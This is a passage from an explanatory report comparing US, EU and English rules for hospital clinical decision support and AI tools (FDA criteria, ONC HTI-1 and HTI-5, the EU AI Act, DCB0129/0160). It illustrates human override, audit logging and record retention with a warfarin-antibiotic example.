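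On the other hand, the hold temporarily rules out one antibiotic and leaves the others available, so it doesn't choose a treatment. It also shows the reason to both the doctor and the pharmacist, and the pharmacist can release the order after looking at the same facts. The final decision rests on a person's judgement, which is the purpose of the fourth criterion.

The second argument seems stronger for a hold that a person can release quickly than for a block that nobody can release. It is weaker still in an emergency, because Mondaq warns that software issuing time-critical directives is likely to be regulated as a device. A rule that held a carbapenem order for a man in septic shock would be much harder to defend than the warfarin rule.

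It may also matter which company's software blocks the order. A company whose CDS Hooks service only returns warnings can say that it sells advice, but that would be harder to argue for a company that advertises automatic blocking, because the criteria depend on what the software is intended to do. Before buying such a product, a hospital should ask the supplier in writing whether it considers the blocking function a device, and why.

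The FDA does not require software outside the device definition to enforce clinical rules, and the four criteria for that exclusion do not set a retention period for decision logs.

### What HTI-1 required of record systems

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for record systems. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). The certification criteria therefore influence what nearly every US hospital buys, although they impose duties on developers, not hospitals.

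ONC's HTI-1 rule, released in December 2023, divided decision support into two kinds. Evidence-based interventions apply published knowledge, as the coded warfarin rule does. ONC's *Decision support interventions* defines predictive interventions as technology that derives relationships from training data and produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A language model that recommends antibiotics fits this definition, but ONC leaves developers to decide whether their own products do.

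HTI-1 required record systems to support "source attributes", facts about where a tool came from and how it works, for both kinds of decision support intervention. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* (2024) lists 13 for evidence-based interventions and 31 for predictive ones. The shorter list includes the supporting publication, the developer, and whether the tool uses the patient's sex or date of birth. The longer list adds training, testing and uses the developer warns against. Developers also had to manage the risks of the predictive interventions they supplied, for example by analysing whether the output was reliable and fair.

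The third requirement was user feedback. According to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), the system must let users give feedback on evidence-based interventions. The stored data must include the intervention, the action taken, any user comment, and the user, date and location. If the doctor objects to the warfarin hold, the rule's owner can later see who objected, when, and what happened to the order. But the required fields don't include the drug list the rule used, the rule's version or the pharmacist's approval, so they can't replace the hospital's own audit log.

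The requirement also doesn't cover predictive interventions, so a certified record system must accept complaints about the warfarin rule, which was correct, but doesn't have to accept complaints about the model that recommended the antibiotic.

### What HTI-5 removes and keeps

ONC published its final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027 and one deadline in 2030. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven. The final rule removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged.

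| Requirement | Coded warfarin rule | Language model | After HTI-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source attributes | 13 | 31 | Removed |
| Risk management by the developer | Not required | Required | Removed |
| User feedback | Required | Not required | Kept |

National Law Review reports that the feedback function remains, renumbered as § 170.315(b)(11)(ii)(B). ONC also deleted a reference to drug interaction and allergy checks from the same criterion, but certified systems still appear to need to check for interactions. Medications and allergies remain among the data that evidence-based interventions must support, and interaction checks at order entry have their own criterion, which appears neither in ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* nor in National Law Review's list of final removals.

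The surviving criterion falls well short of a binding rule, because a warning that the doctor can dismiss is enough to meet it. ONC's *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* explains that ONC expects checks only on structured data and lets the developer choose how to alert the user.

Certification also doesn't require a check when staff update a drug list. Suppose a nurse confirms a list without warfarin, the doctor signs the antibiotic order, and the woman's daughter then arrives with a box of Coumadin (warfarin). The nurse adds it to the list, but a certified system doesn't have to check it against the antibiotic order. The hospital's own coded rule has the same gap, because it runs only when someone places, changes or renews an order. Informatics staff should make it run when the drug list changes too. Until they do, the nightly search for violations would find the conflict,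 but the woman may already have had a first dose by then.

An earlier rule, HTI-4, added a criterion for "workflow triggers", under which a record system calls outside decision support through CDS Hooks. HTI-5 does not change the HTI-4 criteria, so more hospitals may be able to connect an outside rule service.

### ONC's reasons and the hospitals' objections

ONC argues that many certification requirements divert money from innovation and no longer lead developers to adopt or improve the functions they cover. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC often judged requirements by whether the function was already widely adopted. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified record system, and ONC reasons that well-established functions will survive without a mandate. Its more specific reason for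 dropping source attributes is that developers said most clinical users didn't engage with them.

Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet AI tools without standard disclosures, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

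ONC may be right that few doctors read source attributes, since a doctor with a patient waiting has little reason to open a list of 31 facts about a model. Low use by clinicians is still weak evidence that the information had no value, because the AI committee needs those facts before it approves the model, and one careful reading by the committee could protect thousands of patients. The argument from wide adoption is also weak, because developers had less than two years to make source attributes a normal part of their products.

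Developers can still provide the information, and a hospital with enough bargaining power can require it by contract. Lower prices are unlikely to make up for the loss, because ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology.

ONC proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria, including those on recording events, protecting the records from tampering and producing audit reports. The Hospital Association warned that this could shift risk and cost from developers to hospitals. The final rule keeps the criteria, but ONC says it will consider its approach again in future rulemaking.

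These security logs mainly show who opened or changed a patient's record. They help establish that a particular pharmacist approved an order, but certification doesn't require them to contain the model's raw output or the data behind a rule's result.

ONC is working on a further proposal, HTI-6, and says it may return to AI oversight. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also says it wants future data connections to "move beyond read-only interactions". That would make it easier for an AI agent to write to the record, so limits on what the agent may write would matter more.

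### Accreditation, discrimination and record keeping

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

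The guidance is voluntary and isn't an accreditation standard, so a hospital doesn't fail a Joint Commission inspection just for departing from it. Hospitals can still use its list of elements to check their own arrangements. For the antibiotic model, the monitoring element would cover weekly counts of holds and overrides, and the reporting element would cover near misses that the hold stopped.

The federal non-discrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act is binding on hospitals that receive federal funds, which nearly all do. Since May 2025, these hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each such tool.

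"Tool" here includes simple flowcharts as well as AI. The hospital's warfarin rule uses none of the listed characteristics. If the committee added the age limit of 65 from Malone and colleagues' table, the hospital would have to consider whether the limit was justified. It probably would be, because the evidence on bleeding comes from older patients. The model is harder to assess because it receives the woman's age and sex with every question, and nobody can see directly how they affect the answer. The hospital could test this by changing only the age or sex in its scripted patients and comparing the recommendations.

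HTI-5 makes the hospital's duty under the non-discrimination rule harder to meet. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the HTI-1 disclosures as information that could help with that duty. Developers of certified systems no longer have to support those disclosures, but the hospital's duty remains.

US law has no single retention period for AI decision logs. The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and to keep certain security documentation for six years. The six-year requirement clearly covers policies and records of required assessments, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers every line of a raw log. Medicare requires hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years, and state law may require longer, especially for children's records.

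It is unclear whether a model's withheld draft belongs in the medical record, since no doctor saw it. The safest policy is to keep the decision log for as long as the patient's record, and for at least six years. If a patient sues two years after a bleed, the hospital will need the log regardless of the minimum retention period.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest operating duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if European device law requires an outside body to assess the device. Software sold to inform treatment decisions usually needs such an assessment, so a model sold to recommend antibiotics would normally be high-risk.

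The duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In a separate revision of device law, the European Commission has proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties wouldn't apply directly. A hospital planning for 2028 should track that proposal.

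Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system. A doctor who rejects the antibiotic the system recommends and prescribes another is overriding its output. The design must also help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

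This doesn't give the doctor a right to override the warfarin hold. The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, so a short coded rule falls outside it. A large rule engine that draws its own inferences from medical knowledge might count as AI, as might a hold that depends on a language model to find "Coumadin" in a clinic letter. Letting a pharmacist release the order would help the hospital whether or not the hold counts as AI.

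Article 26 also requires hospitals to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital would struggle to defend using a model that recommends drugs without a drug list. Blaming the developer might not be enough if the hospital's own record system failed to send the list.

High-risk systems must record events automatically. The hospital must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be long enough to investigate a bleed nine days after the order, but far too short for a fault that lasts for years, like the one in Boston's amiodarone alert. But data-protection law requires a hospital to have a reason for keeping identifiable patient data. A hospital could keep full entries for as long as the medical record and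 let more staff use anonymous weekly counts.

A hospital that builds its own tool by setting up a general-purpose model for a high-risk use may count as the system's provider under the Act. It would then be responsible for the design, testing and documentation that a supplier would otherwise handle.

### Safety cases in England

England has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. They are mandatory for the organisations and products in their scope. Both cover health software in general, so they apply to the AI model and the coded clinical rules. NHS England has been reviewing them, so a hospital starting a project should check for a newer version. Medical device law may also apply.

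Under both standards, a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, oversees the work. The organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists what could harm a patient, the possible causes, and the measures that control the risk. It then writes a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the software is safe enough for a stated use. An invented hazard-log entry for the woman on warfarin could read:

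```
HAZARD         Patient on warfarin receives trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole
               after the model recommends it
HARM           Serious bleeding, possibly after discharge
CAUSES         Model receives no drug list
               Warfarin appears only in a clinic letter
               Drug code missing from the coded rule
CONTROLS       Order held until a pharmacist approves it
               Nightly search for patients receiving both drugs
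EVIDENCE       Scripted patients passed, rule version 1.0
               Hold demonstrated in the live record system
RISK LEFT      Drug supplied through an outside pharmacy
OWNER          Pharmacist who specialises in blood thinners
```

The standards don't contain a warfarin rule, but they come closer than the other regimes to making one compulsory. If the hospital's safety case relies on the hold to reduce risk to an acceptable level, the hospital must put it in place and check that it works. Disabling the hold would remove part of the justification for using the model.

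A new version of the model also requires a review of the safety case. The manufacturer reviews its own hazards under DCB0129, and the hospital decides under DCB0160 whether its controls are still adequate. The quality of this work depends heavily on who does it. A hazard log can look complete but omit the cancer clinic's separate ordering system if nobody on the team knows about it.

The safety file, which includes the hazard log and the safety case, must remain up to date for the life of the system. The standards set no separate retention period for individual decisions. Decisions that form part of a patient's record follow the NHS records code, under which hospitals keep most adult records for eight years after the patient's last treatment.

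### The requirements side by side

| Regime | Must the hospital enforce a rule? | Must a person be able to review or override? | What must be recorded, and for how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA criteria for software that isn't a device | No | Yes, a professional must be able to review the basis | No period for decision logs |
| ONC certification after HTI-5 | No, but the system must be able to warn about interactions | No override rule | User feedback on coded rules, and security logs |
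| Joint Commission and Coalition guidance | No, it is voluntary | Advises oversight through hospital governance | Advises monitoring and reporting of safety events |
| US non-discrimination rule | No clinical rule, but hospitals must reduce discrimination risks | No override rule | No period for decision logs |
| HIPAA and Medicare record rules | No | No | Security documentation for six years, medical records for at least five |
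| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Yes, for the AI system's output | Automatic logs for at least six months |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 in England | Yes, if the safety case relies on it | Depends on the controls in the safety case | Hazard log and safety case for the life of the system |
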